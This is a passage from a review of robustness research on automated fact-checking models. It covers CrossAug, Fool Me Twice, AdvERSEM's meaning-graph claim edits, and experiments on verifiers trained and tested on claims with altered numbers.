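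| With paraphrased claims | 84.33 | 59.02 | 52.53 | 40.60 |
| Reweighting | 85.56 | 61.87 | 49.92 | 43.80 |
| Product of experts | 86.50 | 65.30 | 51.07 | 46.69 |
| CrossAug | 85.34 | 68.90 | 51.78 | 44.17 |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.70 | 61.00 | 51.96 | 43.06 |
| CrossAug, edited evidence only | 85.87 | 67.06 | 51.46 | 43.70 |

CrossAug gained 10.1 points on the symmetric set and lost 0.8 on FEVER. Liu and colleagues report that CLEVER later beat it on the symmetric set by at least 5.85 points. The symmetric items have the same structure as CrossAug's training items, so the manipulated claims are a better test of unfamiliar changes. CrossAug gained only 2.1 points on those. Adding paraphrased claims to the training data gained 2.9 points on the manipulated claims but almost nothing on the symmetric set. This fits the fact that many of Thorne and Vlachos's rules for manipulating claims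 reword them. The difference between the two methods on the manipulated claims is smaller than the variation between runs, so neither is clearly better there.

Most of the gain on the symmetric test set comes from editing the evidence, which alone raised the score by 8.3 points, compared with 2.2 for adding new negative claims alone. One likely reason is that many negative claims contain a negation, so labelling them REFUTED strengthens FEVER's existing link between negation and that label. Edited evidence counteracts this link, as in VitaminC. However, both versions score about the same on the manipulated claims, so the advantage of edited evidence seems limited to tests in which the evidence changes.

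The Fool Me Twice scores are all below 50%, worse than guessing between two labels, probably because these models often predicted NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is never correct there. CrossAug generates only SUPPORTED and REFUTED items, so it may raise scores on two-label tests partly by making models less likely to predict NOT ENOUGH INFO. This can't fully explain the symmetric gain, since new claims alone and edited evidence alone both appear to add only REFUTED items, yet their symmetric scores differ by 6 points.

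Lee and colleagues also trained on small samples of FEVER, from 240 to 2,427 items. With 2,427 items, about 1% of the data, plus the items CrossAug generated from them, BERT scored higher on the symmetric set than ordinary BERT trained on all of FEVER. This comparison somewhat favors CrossAug, because the 1% excludes the human-written pairs from which BART learned to write negative claims, and because ordinary BERT's full-data score was low, at 58.77%. Product of experts gave little or no benefit at these sample sizes, except on Fool Me Twice.

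### Fool Me Twice: a game that rewards difficult claims

For *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) recruited Google employees to play a game with two roles. One player, the author, receives a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim and marks one or two passages as evidence. While the author types, the screen shows which sentences a keyword search would find and highlights the words that led to them, so the author can reword the claim to make the evidence harder to find.

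Another player, the voter, sees two claims and has to pick the false one before time runs out. A correct answer is worth up to 120 points, but the voter loses points to the author by waiting or asking for hints. If the voter picks the wrong claim, neither player earns points from the vote, so the author's best strategy is to write a claim that people can judge correctly only after careful reading. This also discourages unfair or mislabelled claims.

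One false claim was that Elizabeth II changed the name of her house from Saxe-Coburg and Gotha to Windsor after her accession, rejecting "House of Edinburgh". According to the evidence, she declared in 1952 that Windsor would continue as the name. Nearly every detail in the claim sounds right, and a voter has to notice that she did not change the name.

Fool Me Twice contains 12,968 claims, 10,419 of them for training, and about half are true. Voters chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined the 25 claims that gave voters the most trouble and removed three with errors. They also sampled 50 development claims that both people and models had misjudged, and found that two had the wrong label and two lacked a necessary piece of evidence. Some accepted labels depend on loose wording. The claim that composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin counts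 as true because he married his cousin, though strictly the child of a first cousin is a first cousin once removed.

The same 50 claims show the strategies people use when they have a reason to make a claim difficult. About a quarter required reasoning about time, and another quarter required arithmetic, definitions or other inference. Another 22% relied on paraphrase, and 16% led readers to a related passage that didn't settle the question. Most of the remaining claims used disagreements within Wikipedia. Eisenschlos and colleagues don't list simple negation, which FEVER annotators habitually used, among the strategies.

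Claims in Fool Me Twice also contain fewer cues to their labels. A BERT model given only the claim scored 61.9% on Fool Me Twice, compared with 79.1% on FEVER's two-label claims. With gold evidence, BERT scored 78.1% on Fool Me Twice and 93.3% on FEVER. Each model was trained on the dataset it was tested on, and Fool Me Twice has about a tenth as many two-label training claims as FEVER, so the smaller training set may explain part of both gaps.

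Finding the evidence was a bigger obstacle. A keyword search found 21.2% of the needed passages among its top five results, half its rate on FEVER. Dense Passage Retrieval, which compares meanings instead of matching words, found 42.6%, fairly close to its 50.4% on FEVER. The claims' writers had been trying to evade a keyword search, which may be why its rate fell more. With the better search, the full system was 64.2% accurate, barely above the model that received no evidence.

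Eisenschlos and colleagues did not train on FEVER and test on their own claims, or the reverse. Pan and colleagues later did both with RoBERTa-large, two labels and gold evidence:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Fool Me Twice | 84.02 |
| Fool Me Twice | FEVER | 91.46 |
| FEVER | VitaminC | 79.79 |
| Fool Me Twice | VitaminC | 78.56 |

A larger model that had never trained on the players' claims thus did better on them than the smaller BERT that had. These claims are hard for a FEVER verifier of this size, but it still does reasonably well on them when given gold evidence. The results of training on Fool Me Twice and testing on other datasets are more useful to a developer. On FEVER, a model trained on Fool Me Twice, with a tenth of the data, came within about 3.5 points of one trained on FEVER's own claims with whole paragraphs as evidence. It trailed the FEVER model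 by 1 to 5 points on five datasets of climate, science, health, COVID-19 and search-question claims.

Its largest deficit, 5.3 points, was on COVID-Fact. Pan and colleagues did not equalize the training set sizes in this comparison, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap. Still, the result does not suggest that training on ingenious human-written claims prepares a model for COVID-Fact's simple word substitutions. Neither study tested a model trained on Fool Me Twice against rewritten versions of existing claims, so the dataset's effect on robustness to claim manipulation is unknown.

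### AdvERSEM: editing a graph of the claim's meaning

Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025), in *AdvERSEM*, change a claim by first converting it into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who did what to whom. One of their prompts uses the sentence "Patrick Makau finished the marathon in 2 hours". In simplified form, its graph is:

```
finish-01
  ARG0: person (Patrick Makau)
  ARG1: run-02
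    ARG0: the same person
    ARG1: marathon
    duration: 2 hours
```

The label "finish-01" stands for one dictionary sense of the verb. ARG0 is whoever performs the action and ARG1 is what the action applies to. Makau appears twice because he both ran and finished. The graph leaves out grammar and word order, so "The marathon was finished by Patrick Makau in 2 hours" would have the same graph.

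An edit adds, removes or rearranges parts of the graph. Adding a negative marker to "finish-01" produces "did not finish", and placing the whole graph under "doubt-01" produces a sentence in which somebody doubts that Makau finished. OpenAI's GPT-4o converts the claim into a graph, edits the graph according to an instruction and writes a new sentence from the result. Dhole and colleagues designed 17 kinds of edit and set aside those with an unpredictable effect on the verdict. Two further edits change the sentence directly, one by replacing names and the other by replacing dates and numbers.

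GPT-4o also checks the labels by comparing each new claim with the original. If the edit is meant to reverse the verdict, the two claims must contradict each other. If it is meant to preserve the verdict, the paper says each claim must follow from the other, but the printed prompt uses a much weaker test, checking only that the claims don't contradict each other. For example, one edit meant to preserve the verdict added "and it was released in 2015" to a claim about a record. The addition doesn't contradict the original, but it could make a true claim false.

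Contradiction is also not enough to show that an edit reversed a claim's verdict, because two contradictory claims can both be false. If a film came out in 1968, for example, the claims that it came out in 1986 and in 1987 are both false. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the label on 23 of 24 verdict-preserving edits but only 13 of 33 verdict-reversing edits.

These labels matter because they are used in training. The published percentages imply that the training data contain 627 original claims from FEVER 2.0 and 3,467 edited versions that passed GPT-4o's check. Of these edited versions, 855 were meant to reverse the verdict. If the human sample is typical, roughly 500 of those 855 have the wrong label.

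Dhole and colleagues therefore corrected 200 edited claims by hand for testing. These are variations on only 20 FEVER 2.0 claims, with about 20 examples of most types of edit. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. "Ordinary" is GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the original claims, and "AdvERSEM" is the same model fine-tuned on the original and edited claims together. The other columns show models without this fine-tuning.

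| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | AdvERSEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict stays the same** | | | | | | |
| Topic added | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Source added | 80 | 80 | 74 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Related event added | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Structure reversed | 95 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Hedge | 90 | 85 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
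| Focus shifted | 90 | 80 | 79 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| **Verdict reverses** | | | | | | |
| Adverb such as "definitely not" | 53 | 67 | 53 | 68 | 68 | 79 |
| "Not" added | 65 | 88 | 59 | 65 | 82 | 94 |
| "Not" removed (3 claims) | 67 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Weak negation such as "hardly" | 60 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 55 | 80 |
| Hedge | 50 | 60 | 45 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

All four untrained models were much more accurate on edits that didn't change the verdict than on edits that did. Llama was the weakest, and GPT-4o got only half of the hedges that reversed the verdict right. Much stronger models now exist, so the effect of training will stay relevant longer than these scores.

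Ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the original FEVER 2.0 claims from 82.1% to 88.5%, but on the edited claims only from 77.3% to 79.3%. Its accuracy on weak negations fell by 15 points, or three claims. Adding the AdvERSEM claims to training raised accuracy on the edited claims to 86.4%, or about 14 more correct verdicts out of 200. Because the claims are related, this result is less certain than it would be with 200 independent claims. Llama's accuracy rose by only 3 points with the same addition, which could easily be noise.

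In the main results, training with AdvERSEM barely changed accuracy on the original claims. The model scored 89.7%, one more correct verdict than with ordinary training. In another experiment in the paper, ordinary training scored 89.7% and AdvERSEM 86.3%. AdvERSEM matched ordinary training there only when Dhole and colleagues chose more of the edits that had caused errors on development data. With a third of the original training claims, AdvERSEM scored 82.9% and ordinary training 80.0%.

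The same generator produced the training and test edits from the same instructions, so the gain on edited claims shows that the model learned those edits, not that it is robust in general. Hedged claims are a particular worry because a model that improves on them may have learned AdvERSEM's convention that reported doubt counts as denial. For example, one reversed claim is that the general public doubts that Andrew Kevin Walker was born in 1864 and is a screenwriter. Evidence about Walker doesn't show what the public doubts, so under FEVER's rules the label should be NOT ENOUGH INFO.

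A test on another dataset points the same way. Dhole and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on FEVER 2.0 claims and tested it on edited claims from AVeriTeC. The table averages their published scores:

| Training | Graph edits, verdict same | Graph edits, verdict reversed | Substitutions, verdict same | Substitutions, verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 39.5 | 78.5 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 38.5 | 79.8 | 27.8 |
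| AdvERSEM | 78.8 | 59.7 | 79.3 | 34.5 |

Compared with ordinary training, training with AdvERSEM raised accuracy by 21 points on graph edits meant to reverse the verdict and lowered it by 4 points on those meant to preserve it. For hedges alone, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 67.7% when the hedge was meant to reverse the verdict and fell from 81.6% to 72.4% when it was not. Both changes would be expected if the model had become more inclined to treat any hedge as a reversal. Only GPT-4o checked the labels of these test claims, so some of the improvement may come from learning the generator's mistakes.

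The substitutions of names, dates and numbers are the closest thing in the paper to a test on unseen edits. Dhole and colleagues describe this model as trained on graph edits, although it is not entirely clear from their account whether substitutions were also used in training. Its accuracy averaged 56.8% across all the substitutions, compared with 56.1% for the untrained model. On graph edits, training raised accuracy from 63.0% to 71.2%. Training therefore helped with graph edits to claims from a new source, but hardly at all with substitutions. The pattern was the same for Llama when it was trained and tested on AVeriTeC, with AdvERSEM raising accuracy by about 10 points on graph edits and by half a point on substitutions.

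### Machine-edited and human-written claims

Machine editing can produce training claims in large numbers, and a developer can choose which changes to include. Its main risk is wrong labels. In Fool Me Twice, voters check every claim they play, and even among the 50 difficult claims that Eisenschlos and colleagues sampled, only four were faulty. People also make claims difficult in ways that a fixed list of edits leaves out, such as directing the reader to the wrong passage.

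None of these papers trains the same verifier on equal numbers of machine-edited and player-written claims. Pan and colleagues made a related comparison with FEVER's human-written claims. They trained BART on FEVER to write a claim that a given piece of evidence would support, refute or leave open, then had it write six claims for each piece of evidence in other datasets. One verifier trained on these generated claims and another on the same number of FEVER claims. The researchers then trained each verifier further on 150 real items from the target dataset. All scores are macro-F1 on ordinary items:

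| Test set | FEVER claims | Generated claims | FEVER claims, then 150 real items | Generated claims, then 150 real items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 45.64 | 51.67 | 48.13 | 52.80 |
| SciFact | 47.57 | 54.63 | 77.41 | 59.00 |
| PubHealth | 20.69 | 69.82 | 47.03 | 70.45 |

Without real items, the generated claims did better on all three, partly because BART wrote them from evidence on the right subject. On SciFact, however, the human-written claims were 18 points ahead after further training. Pan and colleagues found that around 30% of the generated claims didn't match their labels, and suspect these errors conflicted with what the model learned from the real items.

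A developer who wants a robust system would still need to know whether training on some kinds of machine edits helps with others. Liu and colleagues count defences against only 10 of the 38 claim attacks in their survey, and list CrossAug only as a defence against symmetric claim-evidence pairs. AdvERSEM separates its edits by kind, so it would be fairly easy to test this directly by leaving one kind out of training and measuring accuracy on it. Dhole and colleagues don't report such a test for their graph edits, but researchers have tried this with altered numbers.

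## Training on claims with altered numbers

Aarnes and Setty tested how changing the numbers in a claim affects a verifier, and whether training can help. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on ordinary claims about quantities raised its accuracy on unedited true claims from 86.35% to 95.83%, but lowered its accuracy on true claims made false by a changed number from 62.80% to 8.65%. When they instead trained the same model on a mixture of ordinary and edited claims, it scored 97.67% on claims altered this way.

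Ordinary fine-tuning added little robustness in the AdvERSEM experiments. Here it raised the model's benchmark score but removed most of the robustness the model already had.

### Six ways to edit a number

The claims come from QuanTemp, the collection of real claims about quantities and dates. Aarnes and Setty reduced the verdicts to True and False and removed the summaries in which fact-checkers state their conclusions. Their test set has 264 true claims and 615 false ones. The median length of the evidence is about 535 words.

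A program finds the numbers in a claim and changes them in one of six ways. Most of the fragments below come from the paper. The last column gives the number of true claims in the test set that each edit made false.

| Edit | Original | Verdict stays True | Verdict becomes False | Test claims made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out number | "3.5%" | "three point five percent" | "thirty-five percent" | 216 |
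| Approximation | "50 years" | "about 50 years" | "about 5 years" | 139 |
| Range | "30 million" | "25–35 million" | "10–15 million" | 190 |
| Masked number | "3.5%" | – | "####" | 216 |
| Random number | "12 points" | – | "47 points" | 216 |
| Negative number | "5%" | – | "-5%" | 52 |

False claims go through the same edits and always keep the label False. This is usually right, but replacing a number with a range can make a false claim true. If a claim says 25% and the real figure is 28%, changing 25% to "between 20 and 30 percent" makes the claim true, but it is still labeled False. Among edited false claims, most of the trained models make the most errors on those with ranges, and some of the answers counted as errors may be correct.

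Models without any special training had already struggled with the same six edits. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a plain instruction and no examples. The models rejected 79% to 97% of the claims made false by random numbers, but only 25% to 63% of those with negative numbers, often because they took the minus sign for a typing error. No model rejected more than 26% of the claims with masked numbers. In its written reasoning on one masked claim, Gemini treated the "#" signs as a placeholder, filled in the figure from the evidence and concluded that the claim was true.

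When the prompt contained one false claim of each edited kind, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 16% to 68% on masked numbers and from 43% to 76% on negative numbers, but fell from 62% to 44% on true claims with a correct range. The examples made the model more likely to answer False, which helps with label-flipping edits and hurts with label-preserving ones. Fine-tuning leads to the same trade-off.

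### QLoRA and the training mixtures

Fine-tuning all 8 billion of the model's parameters takes a lot of memory. Aarnes and Setty used QLoRA, a cheaper method that stores the original network in a compressed form, with 4 bits per parameter, and leaves it unchanged. Training affects only a small addition to each selected weight matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\quad r = 32$$

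If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* and *A* together contain 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144, or 1.6% as many. *B* starts filled with zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

The experiment compares four kinds of training data: unedited claims alone, and unedited claims mixed with one, five or all six types of edited claim. Half of the items in each mixture are edited. Aarnes and Setty also trained one model on edited claims alone. They used the mixture with all six types to train Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every model received gold evidence.

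### Similar accuracy, opposite robustness

The table gives the 8B model's accuracy after each kind of training. The figures for edited claims pool all the edit types that apply.

| Training | Unedited true claims | True claims, still true after the edit | True claims made false | Unedited false claims | Edited false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35% | 84.92% | 62.80% | 94.30% | 94.83% |
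| Unedited claims only | 95.83% | 95.78% | 8.65% | 96.75% | 97.13% |
| All six edits | 93.18% | 91.38% | 97.67% | 97.40% | 98.05% |

The clean model gets 848 of all 879 unedited claims right, and the model trained on all edits gets 845. Someone who compared them only on an ordinary test set would consider them equal and might choose the clean model, even though their accuracy on label-flipping edits differs by 89 points.

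Aarnes and Setty ran each configuration once, so differences of a few points between mixtures may be noise. A gap of 89 points is much less likely to be noise, and they found nearly the same gap with uncompressed versions of the models, where clean training gave 9.42% and training on all edits gave 98.35%.

The untuned model's scores are less reliable because it often failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the main results leave out those answers. This happened on about 18% of the label-flipping edits. Counting these answers as wrong lowers the untuned model's score from 62.80% to roughly 52%, which is still six times the clean model's score. The untuned model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the fine-tuned models give only a verdict. But the lack of reasoning can't be what caused the clean model's low score, because the model trained on all edits also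 answers without reasoning.

### Why the clean model accepts altered numbers

Aarnes and Setty argue that fine-tuning on clean data teaches the model to confirm a claim's surface form instead of checking the claim against the evidence, because in ordinary training the model never sees a plausible claim whose number conflicts with its evidence.

Real false claims are often false for reasons other than wrong numbers. V and colleagues cite a claim that under a Republican tax plan, American families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. Both figures match the evidence, which has $86,100 and $794. The claim is false because the increase would affect only 8 million households. A model trained on such claims gains little from comparing numbers.

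But the clean model also rejects 97% of false claims, which it probably wouldn't do if it confirmed whatever sounded right. It may be judging from the evidence alone, a possibility that Aarnes and Setty don't test. QuanTemp's gold evidence is the fact-checkers' own justifications, and an article that debunks a claim may differ in tone and content from one that confirms it, even without the summary. One evidence text in *NumPert* begins by quoting the claim it is about, a tweet by Senator Bernie Sanders. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) warn more generally that if the evidence comes from a fact-checking article that states the ruling, a model can copy the ruling without verifying anything.

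If this hypothesis is right, the model ignores the claim and gives every edited claim the same verdict as the original. It would then score about 96% on true claims that stay true, 4% on true claims that become false, and 97% on false claims. The clean model's actual scores are close to these, at 95.78%, 8.65% and 97.13%. However, a model that judged from the claim's wording and ignored only the number would produce the same pattern. Earlier claim-only experiments on FEVER showed how accurately a model can judge claims from their wording alone.

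It would help to settle this if Qwen3-8B were fine-tuned on the same unedited items with the claims removed, then tested in the same way. Always answering False gets 70% of the unedited test claims right. If this evidence-only baseline scored close to 70%, the clean model would have to be using the claim. If it scored close to the clean model's 96.5%, the claim would be almost unnecessary. A claim-only model trained on the same items would test whether the claim alone is enough.

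Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, ran an evidence-only baseline on claims from two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and Snopes, with Google search snippets as evidence. On PolitiFact, a BERT model scored a macro-F1 of 0.359 with evidence alone, 0.292 with claim and evidence, and 0.282 with the claim alone. On Snopes, the three scores were almost equal. They point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could lead to the same evidence, so a model that relies only on the evidence must get one of them wrong. The same problem arises with an edited claim in Aarnes and Setty's test.

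The result may not hold for every source. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) reports that a claim-only model did at least as well as an evidence-only model on most measures for Snopes, but much worse for PolitiFact. PolitiFact is also the largest source of claims in QuanTemp, supplying about a quarter of them, which is some reason to take the hypothesis seriously here.

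Training on edited claims makes the evidence alone less predictive of the label, because the same article now appears with both a true claim and a false one. VitaminC's contrastive pairs do the reverse, keeping the claim fixed and changing the evidence. The edits have this effect only for articles about true claims. None of them turns a false claim into a true one, so an article that debunks a claim appears in training only with the label False. Even the model trained on all edits could therefore answer False whenever it recognises a debunking article, and compare numbers only in the remaining cases. Testing on false claims with their errors corrected would reveal this. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty explain that they left out such claims because a claim can be false for several reasons at once, which often makes it infeasible to correct.

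### Edits that were missing from training

Developers cannot anticipate every edit, so the harder test uses a type of edit that the model has not trained on. The table shows accuracy on true claims made false by each type of edit. "Only this edit" and "all but this edit" describe the training data, which also includes unedited claims in both cases.

| Edit | Untuned | Clean | Only this edit | All but this edit | All six |
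|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out number | 69.59% | 7.41% | 97.22% | 62.04% | 96.30% |
| Approximation | 85.05% | 8.63% | 96.40% | 97.84% | 95.68% |
| Range | 82.35% | 9.47% | 97.37% | 95.26% | 95.79% |
| Masked number | 8.87% | 5.56% | 100.00% | 13.43% | 100.00% |
| Random number | 86.98% | 12.50% | 97.69% | 93.98% | 99.54% |
| Negative number | 27.27% | 7.69% | 98.08% | 67.31% | 98.08% |

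Models easily learn each type of edit from direct examples, but transfer between types varies widely. Training only on random numbers gives 95.68% accuracy on approximations, 76.85% on written-out numbers and 58.80% on masked numbers. Training only on masked numbers gives 100% on masks but at most about 39% on any other type. Training on all five edit types other than masking gives 13.43% on masks, less than training on random numbers alone.

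The masks probably give such different results because a claim with "#" signs is always labelled False. A model can therefore reach 100% accuracy by looking for the sign, without using the evidence. Negative percentages provide a similar cue.

The models do well on approximations, ranges and random numbers even when that type of edit is left out of training. Aarnes and Setty conclude that approximations and random numbers are redundant in the training mixture, but for approximations they overlook the claims that stay true after the edit. The model trained on every edit except approximations rejects 97.84% of the false approximations but accepts only 53.96% of the correct ones. The word "about" itself seems to make the model more likely to reject a claim. A model trained without ranges accepts only 65.79% of correct ranges.

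Three of the edits have both a true and a false version, in equal numbers, so averaging the two scores removes the advantage of a model that simply answers False more often:

| Edit | Untuned | Clean | All but this edit | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out number | 78.5% | 51.6% | 77.6% | 93.8% |
| Approximation | 82.8% | 52.5% | 75.9% | 92.4% |
| Range | 83.8% | 52.4% | 80.5% | 94.5% |

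Training on five kinds of edit transfers to the sixth when compared with clean fine-tuning, raising the average by 23 to 28 points. This repairs most of the damage from clean fine-tuning, but the model still does slightly worse than the untuned model, so there is no transfer relative to that baseline. The second comparison slightly favors the untuned model because its unreadable answers don't count against it. If they did, the fine-tuned models would probably do better on all three edits, mainly because they always give an answer.

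Aarnes and Setty think that written-out numbers need direct training because a model must learn which words match which digits. Yet the model that never trained on them still accepts 93.06% of the correct ones, so it can apparently match "three point five percent" to 3.5%. It does worse on the incorrect ones. In the 2025 study, the program made a written-out number false by raising it by 10%, and some models treated the difference as minor. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a claim essentially true although it gave $13,200 where the evidence had $12,000. If the newer edits follow the same rule (the published examples show larger changes), training on them partly teaches the model how much inaccuracy the dataset tolerates, which may well be less than a careful fact-checker would tolerate.

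The cause of the small loss of accuracy on true claims is also disputed. The model trained on all six edits scores 91.38% on true claims that stay true, compared with 95.78% for the clean model. The model trained on edited claims alone scores 94.49%, from which Aarnes and Setty infer that the unedited examples cause the loss. But a model trained with unedited claims and without random numbers scores 96.51%, the highest of all. This suggests that the random numbers are at least as likely a cause, since they always make a claim false and so encourage a model to reject unfamiliar figures.

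### Near misses

Aarnes and Setty tested whether their models had learned to spot edits without comparing quantities. They grouped the edited claims by how far the new number was from the old one, and compared the untuned model with the one trained on all edits. They argue that a model that only detected edits would improve equally at all distances, or improve most where the change is most obvious.

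| Distance from the original number | Untuned | All six edits | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 87.99% | 95.49% | 7.50 | 62% |
| 10–25% | 90.11% | 98.55% | 8.44 | 85% |
| 25–50% | 94.14% | 99.39% | 5.26 | 90% |
| 50–100% | 94.06% | 98.83% | 4.77 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.69% | 99.60% | 2.91 | 88% |

The gain in points is largest for small changes, but the untuned model already gets 96.69% of the largest changes right, so training could add at most 3.31 points there. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, adjusts for this limit and shows that training helps least with the smallest changes. The model gets over 95% of near misses right, but the pattern of gains doesn't show how. These groups also contain edited false claims, for which the correct answer is False whatever the number.

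### Spanish claims and AVeriTeC

Aarnes and Setty also tested the models on claims from other datasets. The larger set has 2,633 Spanish claims from a 2025 fact-checking competition, with whole fact-checking articles as evidence. The training data included no Spanish examples, though Qwen3 could already process Spanish.

Overall accuracy rose from 96.44% to 97.36%, but this is a poor measure of the training's effect because nearly 96% of the test items are false. Accuracy rose much more on true claims that were made false, from 73.71% to 97.07%, and hardly changed on true claims that stayed true (79.04% before, 79.55% after). So the training carried over to the test set, improving the rejection of altered numbers without a matching loss on correct ones.

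The size of the gain depends on how one counts unreadable answers. The untuned model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of the 717 label-flipping edits, and its 73.71% accuracy covers only those. If every unreadable answer counts as an error, it scores 17.99%. On the 9,090 items of all kinds that both models answered, the trained model scored 2.33 points higher, more than chance would plausibly produce. The paper reports no results on the Spanish claims for a model fine-tuned on clean data, so it is unknown whether training on clean data does the same damage there.

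The result was different on AVeriTeC. Aarnes and Setty took 119 claims about numbers from this dataset and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write evidence passages from the dataset's questions and answers. Adding the edited versions brought the total to 750 items. The trained model scored 93.20%, and the untuned model scored 95.31% on its readable answers. On the 469 items that both models answered, the difference shrank to about one point and could easily be chance.

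The trained model's advantage on AVeriTeC is that it gave a verdict on all 750 items, while the untuned model failed to give a readable one on 281. This matters in practice, but a more forgiving program for reading the answers might solve much of the problem without training. In a test on QuanTemp with a longer prompt, 96.8% of the answers that the strict program rejected contained a proper verdict followed by extra text. A more forgiving program reduced the failure rate from 58.3% to 1.9%. Aarnes and Setty don't report the same check for AVeriTeC.

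### "More than $25 million"

All of these tests change the claim. To test changes to the evidence, Aarnes and Setty selected 11,887 VitaminC items based on real Wikipedia edits to numbers. The third column of the table gives the share of contrastive pairs in which the model judged the claim correctly against both versions of the evidence.

| Training | VitaminC | VitaminC, both halves of a pair | QuanTemp |
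|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96% | 84.25% | – |
| QuanTemp, all six edits | 78.35% | 54.45% | 97.52% |
| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% | 80.86% |
| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% | 98.20% |

The model that was nearly perfect on edited claims did worse than the untuned model. It typically erred by classifying false claims as true. For example, it classified the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" as true when the evidence gave the figure as $24.9 million. Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model checks whether two quantities are roughly equal and ignores the inequality. This is usually enough on QuanTemp, where the edits move the number away from the evidence, but a small difference can decide the verdict on a claim about a threshold.

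The untuned model's unreadable answers are counted as errors here, unlike in the main QuanTemp results. Without them, it scores 96.68%. Compared with that score, training on edited claims lowers performance by 18 points instead of 13, and training on VitaminC raises it by 1.4 points instead of 7.

A prompt that spelled out how to treat thresholds raised the trained model's accuracy from 78.35% to 85.16%. A prompt that asked for step-by-step comparison lowered it to 74.98%, and the model still answered with only a verdict. Fine-tuning had apparently stopped the model from reasoning before it answered and reduced its ability to follow instructions. The untuned model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning per item, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

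Robustness to edited claims and robustness to edited evidence may not be the distinct skills that Aarnes and Setty describe, because a verifier receives one claim and one text at a time, and nothing in them shows which was edited. The more relevant difference may be the material in the datasets. VitaminC has many claims about thresholds, and its evidence is a single sentence with a median length of 26 words, about a twentieth of QuanTemp's. The reverse test supports this. The model trained on VitaminC scored only 79.29% on QuanTemp's unedited claims, so many of its errors on QuanTemp are unrelated to manipulation. Adding edited claims about thresholds to the QuanTemp mixture would show whether they are enough to prevent the $25 million error.

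The mixed training result is the most useful one for a developer. The model trained on both datasets scored about 98% on each and slightly outperformed each specialised model on that model's own test. Its slight lead may come from having about twice as much training data, but the extra data can't explain why it did well on both datasets, since training on either one alone did not give good results on the other.

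### The comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro

Aarnes and Setty report that their small models far outperform OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which received only a plain instruction. On true claims altered to be false, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 73.96% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.91%, compared with 97.67% for the 8B model trained on all edits.

Much of the gap comes from the masked numbers, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17.00% and the trained model 100%. False is a doubtful label for these claims, because "The unemployment rate was ####" doesn't assert any particular rate, so the evidence can't contradict it. Under FEVER's rules the natural label would be NOT ENOUGH INFO, but the models had to choose between True and False. In the 2025 study, even a response that counted as correct explained that the claim was "inherently un-verifiable". Filling in the missing figure and answering True is questionable, but so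 is answering False. Training teaches the dataset's convention of labelling these claims False, which GPT-5.4 Pro had no way of knowing.

Without masked numbers, 1,029 − 216 = 813 edited claims remain. Weighting each model's published accuracy by the number of test claims for each edit, in the order written-out, approximation, range, random and negative, gives:

$$\text{GPT-5.4 Pro: } \frac{0.8606\cdot 216 + 0.9270\cdot 139 + 0.9344\cdot 190 + 0.9014\cdot 216 + 0.3922\cdot 52}{813} \approx \frac{707}{813} \approx 87\%$$

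$$\text{Trained 8B model: } \frac{208 + 133 + 182 + 215 + 51}{813} = \frac{789}{813} \approx 97\%$$

The gap shrinks from about 24 points to about 10. The GPT-5.4 Pro figure is approximate because the published accuracies leave out its unreadable answers, about 3% of the total, so the true weights differ slightly. The same calculation with masks included gives 72% instead of the published 73.96%.

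The 8B model's remaining lead is mostly on random numbers, written-out numbers and negative percentages. On approximations and ranges, the two models are within 3 points. The 8B model had also trained on QuanTemp claims edited by the same program. It is well ahead on unedited true claims too (93.18% against 78.12%), so it has learned how this dataset assigns labels as well as how to deal with altered numbers.

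The masks matter even more for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Trained on all edits, it scored 88.44% on true claims edited to be false, 14 points above GPT-5.4 Pro. Without the masked numbers, it gets 695 of 813 right, or about 85%, and falls slightly behind GPT-5.4 Pro. The main contrast, between the untuned 8B model and the one fine-tuned on clean claims, still holds without the masks. The untuned model's score rises from 62.80% to about 77% and the clean model's from 8.65% to about 9%, so the drop caused by clean fine-tuning becomes larger.

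## Prompted large language models under claim manipulation: FactEval and DECEIVE-AFC

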